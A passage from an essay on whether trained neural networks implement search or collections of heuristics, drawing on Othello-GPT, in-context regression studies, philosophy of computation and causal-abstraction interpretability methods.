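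An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by 29% on average from an initial 95%, and it fell less on sums that didn't fit. They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training and found no earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced. When they switched off the 25 most relevant rule neurons in each layer, accuracy dropped almost to zero at every stage they examined. The sums Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching rules than the sums it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

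Both investigations depended on the researchers' ability to recognise a rule. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves, after looking at many neurons, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6. They acknowledge that people may impose their own abstractions on a model. Simple rules are also easier to find than complicated structures spread over many neurons, so the published examples probably overstate how common simple rules are. Nikankin and colleagues add that their models process numbers of up to three digits as single units, and that models that process one digit at a time might have learned a different method.

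Othello-GPT's architecture may allow few alternatives to heuristics. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. A transformer completes its representation of the board only in its later layers, and the earlier layers that process the next move can't access it. The network therefore has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves each time, in a few steps. Guessing provisionally and correcting the guesses later may be close to the best method available.

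Neither task calls for planning, which is a more serious limitation. Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal, but its training games were random, so training did not favor winning moves. In arithmetic, the alternative to a bag of rules is a procedure like column addition, which isn't a search either. The two results count strongly against the expectation that training finds the compact procedure a programmer would write. They make it more plausible that a network trained to plan would also rely on rules, but this extrapolates to a different kind of task.

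### When planning is itself made of rules

Defenders of the bold hypothesis concede that a network may search or plan, and claim only that heuristics implement the process. This claim depends on a broader sense of "heuristic" than the one used so far. It includes any simple local function learned from data, such as a comparison, a sum or a look-up, whose output later layers can use.

The four-layer ring network is a bag of heuristics in the broad sense, because each of its operations is a very simple rule, but it also compares two candidate steps. Its parts can be heuristics while the whole network searches, just as a computer made of transistors can run a chess program.

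Defenders of the hypothesis admit that almost any computation can be broken down into rules if there is no limit on how many. They reply that people will be able to understand the rules in real networks, perhaps with help from AI, and that this prediction could turn out to be false. A critic answered that a computer is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand. The critic proposed firmer limits, such as requiring each rule to depend on fewer than five earlier rules and influence fewer than five later ones. Tests could refute a hypothesis with such limits, but the defenders preferred to collect more evidence before committing to any.

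To disagree with the realist, a defender of the heuristics view has to drop the concession and claim that no part of a given network compares the predicted consequences of different options. As far as anyone has shown, this is true of Othello-GPT. Its A4 rule applies to one place on the board and does not depend on what a move would lead to. The claim fits the Sokoban network badly if Taufeeque and colleagues are right that competing routes for a box suppress one another until one remains. But the weights that extend those routes from square to square are also simple local rules. Someone who lists those rules and someone who describes the competition between routes can agree on every weight, and they will expect the same result from every intervention.

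## The case that the answer depends on how the network is described

If two people agree about every weight in a network and expect the same result from every experiment on it, but only one of them says that it searches, they may be disagreeing about words. On the strong version of this view, no fact about the network favours one decomposition over another, so "it searches" is true or false only relative to the chosen decomposition. On the moderate version, most decompositions of a given network are wrong, but several correct ones often remain, and people choose among them according to their purpose.

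### Rocks, walls and what would have happened

The strong version has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states by rule. A rock, for example, is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so someone can label its conditions at four successive seconds P, Q, P and Q, and say that it has run an automaton that goes through those states. John Searle similarly argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the steps of the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to an object. If he is right, observers can describe a trained network as running tree search, but they can describe a desk that way too.

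David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. An automaton's rules also cover states and inputs that never occurred, and a physical system implements the automaton only if it would reliably make the corresponding transitions in those cases too. Putnam's labels give no basis for inferring what the rock would have done if someone had warmed it.

Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak. A device with a reliable clock and a dial for the starting state can satisfy it for any automaton without inputs. If the device also records its past inputs and already gives the right outputs, it can satisfy the requirement for an automaton that takes inputs. He therefore added the condition that the several components of an algorithm's state must correspond to distinct physical parts, which must affect one another as the algorithm specifies. In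 the ring of six cells, the four-layer network meets this condition as an implementation of the spreading signal, but the table of 180 answers doesn't.

Chalmers's conditions rule out the claim that every network searches, at least if the parts have to correspond in some straightforward way. A recent theorem establishes a result much like Putnam's for neural networks when investigators may use arbitrarily complicated translations. But Chalmers's conditions still allow one system to implement several algorithms at once, as he accepted, so they can't rule out two descriptions that both get every transition right.

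### Unrolling a loop

One argument for the strong version is specific to neural networks. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) explains that Hershey and colleagues' way of turning rounds of inference into layers works for almost any procedure that repeats a step. Training then adjusts the numbers that the algorithm's designer would otherwise have set. In the paper's earliest example, Gregor and LeCun unrolled a method for representing a signal with as few elements as possible from a large dictionary. The trained network reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of the original method. An unrolled network whose layers all share the same weights resembles a recurrent network.

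In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the equivalence in the other direction, in a dispute about consciousness. Their "unfolding argument" starts from the fact that any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward counterpart, without loops, that gives the same outputs. Behaviour therefore can't show whether a system has the feedback that some theories of consciousness require. Similarly, in the case of search, the recurrent network could be described as iterating and its feedforward counterpart as mapping inputs directly to outputs, though they compute the same thing.

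How much the two share depends on how someone builds the counterpart. Suppose a recurrent version of the ring network has six units, one per cell, and updates them four times. Unrolling it gives the four-layer network with 24 units. The unrolled network has no loop, doesn't reuse the same units and connections in every round, and can't continue to a fifth update. But it still computes every intermediate value in the same order, and each value depends on the same earlier values as before.

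An experimenter could distinguish the recurrent network from the unrolled one by cutting a connection. Suppose the agent is in cell 2, the goal is in cell 4 and a wall separates cells 3 and 4. Cutting the recurrent network's connection from cell 5 to cell 6 stops the signal at cell 5. The unrolled network has a separate copy of that connection in each layer, and cutting only the first copy has no effect here because cell 5 doesn't yet hold a signal.

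None of the definitions of search above requires the same physical parts to do each comparison. If the recurrent network compares options, so does its unrolled copy, and "maps directly" is a misleading description of that copy. Unrolling shows that a network can iterate without a loop, but it doesn't show that whether a network iterates depends on how it is described. The argument could instead use a counterpart that shares only the outputs, since a wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate the same mapping without intermediate rounds. But that network would differ internally from the recurrent one, as the signal differs from the table.

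### Fitting a line inside a forward pass

The strong version is more plausible in a dispute about transformers that perform linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), followed by a new input whose output the transformer must predict. Every output is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input, with coefficients w that change from prompt to prompt. The transformer's weights stay fixed, so it has to work out each new relationship in its activations.

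*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that transformers trained on inputs of 20 numbers learned linear functions from examples in the prompt nearly as well as ordinary least squares, the textbook method that minimises the squared error on the examples. Least squares is exact once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

Several procedures could produce such predictions. Here X is the table of inputs, y is the list of outputs, and S is XᵀX, which records how the inputs vary together.

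- Least squares: w = S⁻¹Xᵀy
- Ridge regression: w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy
- Gradient descent: wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − Xᵀy), starting from w₀ = 0
- Newton's method: Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with wₖ = MₖXᵀy

Ridge regression pulls the coefficients towards zero by an amount that depends on λ, which helps when the examples are noisy. Gradient descent here adjusts the coefficients instead of a network's weights. This form of Newton's method improves an estimate M of the inverse of S. It is called "second-order" because it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

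A small example shows how closely these procedures can agree. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). The correct coefficient is then 3, with S = 5 and Xᵀy = 15. With η = 0.1 and M₀ = 0.1, the estimates are as follows.

| Updates completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.625 | 2.813 |
| Newton's method | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.813 | 2.988 | 3.000 |

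One Newton update gives the same estimate as two gradient steps, two updates match four steps, and three match eight. From this starting point the match is exact for every prompt, so you can't tell from the final output alone which procedure produced it. Ridge regression with λ = 5/3 also gives 2.25 here, but that is a coincidence of this prompt. If the second pair is removed, two gradient steps and one Newton update both give 0.57, while ridge regression gives 1.125.

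*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) made the gradient-descent description popular. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended it to networks trained to predict the next element of a sequence. Their sequences came from simple systems in which each state is a fixed linear function of the previous one, plus more complicated variants. They asked whether the network minimises

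L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

where the sum runs over the states s seen so far and Φ is the network's provisional rule for getting from one state to the next. They proved that one layer of simplified attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different positions, can carry out one gradient step on this objective. When they trained such a layer, it came out almost exactly as the proof described.

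For a deeper network, with six layers of simplified attention, von Oswald and colleagues found a compressed formula with 16 parameters per attention unit instead of 3,200, but they could not connect it exactly to their theory. Using probes, they could read both the next state and a version of the input rescaled so that no direction dominates, more accurately in later layers. They propose that the network rescales the inputs over several layers and then needs only one gradient step to come close to regularised least squares, or ridge regression. Their account of this one network therefore includes two of the rival descriptions, gradient descent and ridge regression.

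Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues had already found, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), that the predictor that best matches a transformer depends on the network and the data. Their 16-layer transformer agreed most closely with least squares when the examples had no noise, but other predictors fitted better with more noise or fewer layers. Large networks behaved like Bayesian predictors, which weigh every possible set of regression weights w by its probability given the examples. Under the usual Gaussian assumptions, ridge regression gives the mean of the Bayesian answer, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so "it does ridge regression" and "it computes the Bayesian average" describe the same function.

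The choice between gradient descent and Newton's method is more substantive. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, read a prediction from every layer of a 12-layer transformer. Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton updates, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The researchers then used inputs whose variance was 100 times greater in some directions than in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on this data, whereas the transformer still performed like Newton's method after 21 updates. The test is less informative in the last layers, because all the methods end at the least-squares answer.

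Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, since another such method, BFGS, also tracked the layers. They acknowledge a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. Ordinary gradient descent is the wrong description of their network, but the evidence doesn't establish a single right one.

### Where the descriptions part

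Prompts unlike the training data distinguish the descriptions further. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues altered a few examples in a prompt to push the prediction to a value they chose (*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, 2024). If a transformer runs least squares, an alteration should have the same effect on its prediction as on that of least squares. The two predictions agreed less as the chosen value became more extreme, and least squares gave clearly different answers on prompts designed to control the transformers' predictions. Alterations designed for one-step gradient descent made standard transformers' predictions less accurate but didn't push them to the chosen value.

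Large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights also did not share weaknesses, although they performed about equally well on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues do not conclude that the networks learned different algorithms, because the same algorithm with different parameters might also explain the result. Their test compares outputs, and someone would have to decide how much two computations may differ before they count as different algorithms.

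*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) describes networks trained on prompts with varying levels of noise. GD++, the accelerated form of gradient descent that von Oswald's group had proposed, handled the full range of noise poorly, while the trained networks did better. Shifts in the data may undermine the neat descriptions even more. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on regression failed once the distribution of prompts changed, and interprets this as a sign of memorization rather than a general procedure. Failure on unfamiliar prompts counts against least squares as a description of everything a network does, but it is weaker evidence about how the network handles familiar ones.

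The network's size also limits which algorithms it could be running. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) finds that a two-layer transformer is about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. The known way to build gradient descent into this kind of transformer needs three layers for just two steps, so the network seems too small to be taking four, although a construction with fewer layers might exist. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether training produces gradient descent at all, and *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise questions whether results from simplified networks apply to standard ones.

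These disagreements are about the networks, so they count against the strong version. But one disagreement persists even when the weights are fully known. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained simplified transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. After training, one attention unit per layer was enough, and its weights were so regular that the researchers could write the whole computation as a short update rule. The rule reproduced the activations at every layer with an average squared error below 0.0006.

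For regression, this is the rule that von Oswald's group had called GD++. Each layer rescales the examples so that no direction dominates, and adjusts the prediction using the outputs of examples that resemble the new input. In the gradient-descent reading, the adjustment is a step towards better coefficients, and the rescaling helps the steps go further. Lutz and colleagues instead give the rescaling the main role, reading it as a loop closely related to Newton's method, with direct prediction at its centre. They also object that gradient descent has to be optimising something, whereas the transformer's training never specified any coefficients to find.

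The objection is partly factual. Akyürek and colleagues could decode the coefficients from the later layers of their transformers, so we can ask whether a given network contains them. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer updates only the product of Φ and the current state. It never stores Φ separately or computes the value of L(Φ). Under Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that an optimizer represent its objective explicitly, this layer is a doubtful case, even though every number it produces is the result of a gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) concedes that it is hard to state mathematically what learning gradient descent would mean for functions in general.

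"Gradient descent with rescaling" and "rescaling with direct prediction" fit the same rule. Once both sides agree on what the network does and doesn't represent, no experiment can decide between the two descriptions. The strong version is right that no fact settles this choice, but that is a much narrower claim than saying there is no fact about what a network computes.

### Choosing a description for a purpose

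The moderate version explains why people might want both readings, since each drew attention to a part of the mechanism that researchers could then improve or reuse. Von Oswald and colleagues thought of the network as minimising an internal objective, which led them to design a new layer that solves the least-squares problem in one go. A two-layer network containing it outperformed the other networks they tested. Lutz and colleagues extracted their rule from the transformer and used it as a stand-alone solver, which needed far fewer iterations than standard methods on badly scaled problems.

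Daniel Dennett gave the best-known philosophical version of this view. Someone can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. In his view, a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, and no further inner fact is needed.

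His 1991 essay "Real Patterns" explains what keeps this from being arbitrary. Roughly, a pattern is real if describing it takes less than listing every detail, even at the price of some errors. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple local rule. Observers notice shapes called gliders that travel across the grid, and can predict where a glider will be without working out every cell. The rule doesn't mention gliders, but they are there to be found. Dennett also allowed that two people might pick out different patterns in the same data, accept different errors, and both predict successfully. He saw no deeper fact that would make one of them right. (Whether brevity can break such a tie is a separate question.)

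This is a moderate view because some descriptions add no predictive power, such as saying that a brick wants to do whatever it does, which predicts no more than its physics. But the intentional stance can't settle whether a network searches, since "it wants to win" fits both a tree-searching chess program and a strong player that relies on learned patterns. Dennett's idea of a real pattern helps answer that question only if it applies to activations as well as moves. The spreading signal in the ring network is a real pattern in this sense, because someone who knows about it can predict what happens when an experimenter blocks cell 6.

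Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, has a different reason for using descriptions that may not be literally true. He thinks advanced systems are more likely to do something stranger than explicit search, but "something stranger" covers so many possibilities that it predicts almost nothing. He prefers to derive predictions independently from several specific mechanisms, even though each is probably wrong, and to trust a prediction more if they agree. He argues that anyone who finds explicit search implausible should propose a better mechanism. One reader replied that biology and neural networks have both turned out to contain simpler structure than people expected, though often not the structure they had guessed.

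Hubinger's argument supports using the search description but doesn't show that it is correct. The argument is compatible with realism, because the description can be probably wrong only if there is a fact about whether the network is searching.

Rubi Hudson, who sees search and heuristics as a spectrum, was more pessimistic, concluding that the conceptual problems might make the inquiry not worth pursuing. Hudson compared several search algorithms and wrote a definition that covers them all: a process starts with sets of options, repeatedly produces new sets from them, and stops at a single action. The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between. Hudson judged this definition too broad to guide the study of a network. Many processes that fit it have no consistent goal, so finding such a process in a network might not reveal the network's goal. Hudson suggested looking instead for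 smaller steps, such as evaluating, eliminating or merging options, but even these labels overlap, since merging two options can have the same effect as changing one and eliminating the other.

A realist can accept most of this, since choosing a definition changes nothing inside a network. Hudson's own proposal relies on that, because looking for evaluation makes sense only if some networks contain it and others don't. The overlap between merging and eliminating shows that some steps have more than one correct name. But if a network's activations never track how good an option is, the network contains no evaluation, whatever its steps are called.

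Hudson's doubt that the inquiry is worth the effort is harder to answer. A researcher who chooses a narrow definition of search can get a clear result, but a negative result rules out only that kind of search, and the network may well approximate a kind that no one has thought to define.

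## Can experiments on a network's insides single out one algorithm?

Realists expect experiments on activations to reveal which algorithm a network runs, while people who think the answer depends on the description expect several algorithms to fit the results of every experiment. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, have a formal test for whether an algorithm fits a network. Since 2025, several groups have asked how many rival algorithms can pass it.

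### Swapping one number between two runs

The test uses causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a high-level algorithm match corresponding interventions on the network. It requires a translation τ from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every permitted intervention I,

τ(network run on x with I) = algorithm run on x with τ(I).

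Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same states as translating the change first and then running the algorithm.

The usual intervention is an interchange, a kind of activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables. They copy those activations into a run on a different input, the base, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

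Suppose someone believes that the four-layer ring network spreads a signal and that one unit in its last layer holds the signal in cell 3.

| Run | Agent | Goal | Wall | Signal in cell 1 | Signal in cell 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 4 | between 3 and 4 | 1/8 | 0 | Anticlockwise |
| Source | 5 | 4 | between 5 and 6 | 1/8 | 1/2 | Anticlockwise |
| Base with the source's cell 3 | 2 | 4 | between 3 and 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | Clockwise |

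Both original runs give "anticlockwise", but the run with the swap should give "clockwise", because the agent's neighbour in cell 3 now has the stronger signal. The geometric rule predicts that the run with the swap will still give "anticlockwise". Its only intermediate quantity is whether the blocked edge lies clockwise between the agent and the goal, which is true in both original runs, so swapping it changes nothing.

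One successful swap is weak evidence, because the answer would also become "clockwise" if the network applied the geometric rule and the unit held the wall's position. The swap would then move the wall to between cells 5 and 6. A source with the goal in cell 3 and the wall between cells 2 and 3 separates the two possibilities. The signal in cell 3 is then 1, so the signal account still predicts "clockwise". Under the geometric rule, the wall would block the agent's way and the answer would stay "anticlockwise".

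A cruder experiment stops the signal procedure after two updates by passing the second layer's values directly to the final comparison. By the earlier count, two updates solve 144 of the 180 situations. In the other 36, the agent is four or five steps from the goal and the signal reaches neither of its neighbours. The geometric rule has no updates to skip, so it still solves all 180. Almost any network might break with half its layers skipped, so which situations fail is more informative than the failure itself. Internal experiments can therefore distinguish procedures that give identical answers.

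### Many explanations of one tiny network

The ring experiment compares a few candidates chosen in advance. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass when you check as many candidates as possible. They wanted to know whether the field's own standards ever make an explanation identifiable, meaning that the permitted evidence rules out every rival.

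They distinguished two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's outputs on its own, and then interpret its neurons. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons whose activations behave like the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The candidate algorithms were arrangements of logic gates. For example, a network could compute "A or B" and "A and B" and then check that the first is true and the second is false, or it could compute "A and not B" and "B and not A" and then check whether either is true.

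When the researchers started with circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each of these circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations. When they started with algorithms, they tried only two and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

One circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. If a researcher counts any activation above 0 as true, the neuron computes "A or B". If only 2 counts as true, it computes "A and B". A few such neurons give hundreds of combinations. These two readings hardly conflict, because the activation is the number of true inputs, which a three-valued variable would describe exactly. Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued variables, so some of their published interpretations may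 have multiplied for the same reason. They also counted the same algorithm in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations. The location matters for editing the network, but not for determining what kind of algorithm it runs.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond four didn't reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

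The standard for circuits was fairly lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs when run alone, even if the parts left out also affected the full network. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, examined stricter standards. They tried more than thirty measures of an explanation's validity on ten systems whose correct explanations they knew, including a microprocessor and a transformer built by compiling a sorting program. They also planted six kinds of subtle error. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six. The only measures that detected all six also disturbed the parts labeled irrelevant in the explanation. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation, but exposing one that is wrong on only a small fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions.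 Stricter tests would probably reject some of the XOR explanations, but more than one could still pass.

### When the translation does the work

A network may spread one variable over many neurons. To find such variables, researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates. They swap a block of these coordinates and translate back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with one block taken from φ(h_source)).

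Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually require φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, when the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with strings of text; that each layer keeps different inputs distinct; that each layer has, for every possible output, some state that would produce it; that the algorithm's steps fit, in order, into the network's layers; and that the network solves the task. They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks, although some networks break the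 ones about distinct inputs and reachable outputs.

The ring shows roughly why the theorem holds. A network might only look up its answers in the table, with a different middle-layer state for each of the 180 situations. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the situation from the state, compute what the signal in each cell would be, and output those six numbers as the layer's coordinates. When the experimenter swaps one of them, the inverse map can return a state that makes the rest of the network give the answer a spreading signal would give. Every swap succeeds even though the network still only looks up answers, because the map computes how the signal spreads. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because they depend on perfect information about the network and its states.

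Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps, because a proof that maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?". With linear maps, algorithms that start by computing one or both equalities fitted the network's early layers much better than its third layer, which seemed to show where the network computed the equalities. With non-linear maps, these algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated a location. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

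The result for language models was starker. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the name accordingly. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, even though those models can't do the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves its task, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

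But the maps' accuracy fell sharply when the test sentences used names that the maps had not been trained on. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a variable that the model uses for any name.

### What could justify a limit on the map

A linear map can't use the theorem's trick because it can't look up a separate replacement for every pair of inputs. In these experiments, it could only rotate or reflect a layer's coordinate axes. For a layer with 16 neurons, that leaves 120 adjustable numbers, and the same axes have to work for every swap. If they do, the layer probably already had the relevant structure. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout.

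A limit still needs a justification beyond preventing an unwelcome result. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features along straight directions in activation space. This is somewhat plausible because each layer generally begins by taking weighted sums of the previous activations, so it can use a linearly encoded quantity immediately. But several later layers together can decode more complicated encodings, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly. A linear test would miss a search that used such features.

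Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear result in their language-model experiment, but admit they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task themselves. Requiring only that the map work on new names and new situations may be easier to defend than requiring linearity, because a map that has memorised its examples should fail on new ones. It is also a weaker requirement, since some non-linear maps generalised to unseen sentences with familiar names.

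Controls with random weights can also reveal when a map or probe performs the computation itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. Probes trained on any layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the same kind of probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

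### An explanation as an answer to stated questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as something they infer from limited data, like a parameter in statistics. They first state which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure errors. If q is a question about the network, the error of an explanation e is

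L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error (apart from differences that the researchers agreed to ignore).

In the ring example, suppose the candidates are the table, the signal and the geometric rule. If the questions cover only the outputs in the 180 situations, all three have zero error, so the outputs can't distinguish them. If the questions also include swaps of the signal in cell 3 and runs with two updates, only one candidate fits a network that spreads a signal. If researchers then allow each candidate an arbitrarily complicated translation, the candidates tie again. Whether the evidence picks out one algorithm therefore depends on the questions and the candidates as well as the network, but once researchers have fixed the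 questions and candidates, the network determines which candidate fits best.

The paper also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose between them, and considering a narrower class of explanations helps. Other times the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and researchers need interventions that disturb the pathways separately. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because two equally simple ones can be mirror images of each other. The paper recommends a pragmatic view of explanations without requiring realists to give up theirs, but notes that a realist looking for the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

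Researchers can sometimes test whether two networks run the same algorithm without proposing candidates for what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure the similarity between networks by how well a linear function can convert one's activations into the other's. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably share an algorithm. Their score runs from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (indistinguishable).

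To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and inspect the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorts and the other counts averaged 0.01. Large differences in algorithm were easier to detect than small ones, which is encouraging for telling search from heuristics.

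A researcher could compare an unknown network with one known to search, but a low similarity score would show only that the two work differently, since the unknown network might carry out another kind of search. The method also compares networks linearly, so it may miss similarities that are encoded nonlinearly. Sun and Toneva argue that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail. For example, their four sorting programs are one algorithm at a coarse level and four at a finer one. They also argue that trying to define when two algorithms are the same without choosing a level leads to absurd results.

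### What a finite number of experiments can establish

Even a well-posed question may take too many experiments to answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of establishing a claim about a network's mechanism. They consider the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false, and ask how much information an average trial provides for telling it apart from the real one. If D* is that amount under the best mix of permitted experiments, and α is the acceptable risk of asserting a false claim, then

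average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*.

For a 5% risk, log(1/α) is about 3, so a claim with D* = 0.1 takes at least 30 trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

Their clearest example is a pair of small, noisy networks, one with feedback between its units and one that passes a signal along a chain. If an experimenter only sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the two behave identically and D* is zero. Recording one unit inside the network tells them apart at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. The example shows both the unfolding argument and its limits, because behaviour at that delay can't reveal the feedback but recording one internal unit can.

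The researchers also measured how many components carry the answer in trained networks. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all were 100% accurate. At a success threshold of 90%, swapping two hidden units transferred the answer in ten networks, while nineteen needed three units and one needed four. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested that some group of at most k attention heads (components that move information between words) was sufficient. Each certification took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions.

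These claims are about how many parts carry the answer, which is much less than identifying an algorithm. But their logical form avoids much of the trouble with XOR. "Some group of two heads is sufficient" remains true if ten different groups are sufficient, so researchers can establish it without finding a unique group. To show that no smaller group was sufficient, they had to rule out every candidate, which took about a thousand interventions per model for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs.

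### Whether search and heuristics both survive

None of the experiments in which more than one algorithm passed the tests compared search with heuristics. The XOR formulas are all short chains of logic gates, and neither they nor the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues fitted to small networks and language models compare candidate actions. These results show that researchers often can't determine which logic gates a network uses or which neurons implement them, but they don't show that a search and a collection of heuristics would pass the same tests.

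Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to every algorithm, including search. With no restrictions on the maps, a researcher could align a search with a network of heuristics, or heuristics with a network that searches. But comparable maps also align a name-picking algorithm with a network whose weights are random. A test that every network passes can't show which algorithm a particular network runs, so the theorem gives the strong description-dependent view no more support than Putnam's rock did.

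The ring example suggests that a good set of experiments would rule out some accounts of the network and leave others open. The swaps and the shortened run would rule out the geometric rule and the table. Swaps can't show whether a unit holds the halved signal or the number of steps to the goal in a different notation, because copying the activation copies both. Either way, the network compares two steps by how far each would leave the agent from the goal. The choice between "rounds of inference" and "24 detectors" would also stay open.

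A larger network might contain both a pathway that compares plans and one that recognises familiar situations, each able to produce the right move when the other fails. An experimenter who disabled only one would see little change and might wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. Disabling each separately and then both together would show that each can compensate for the other. "It searches" and "it runs heuristics" would then both be true, but of different parts of the network, and this would not depend on how we chose to describe it.

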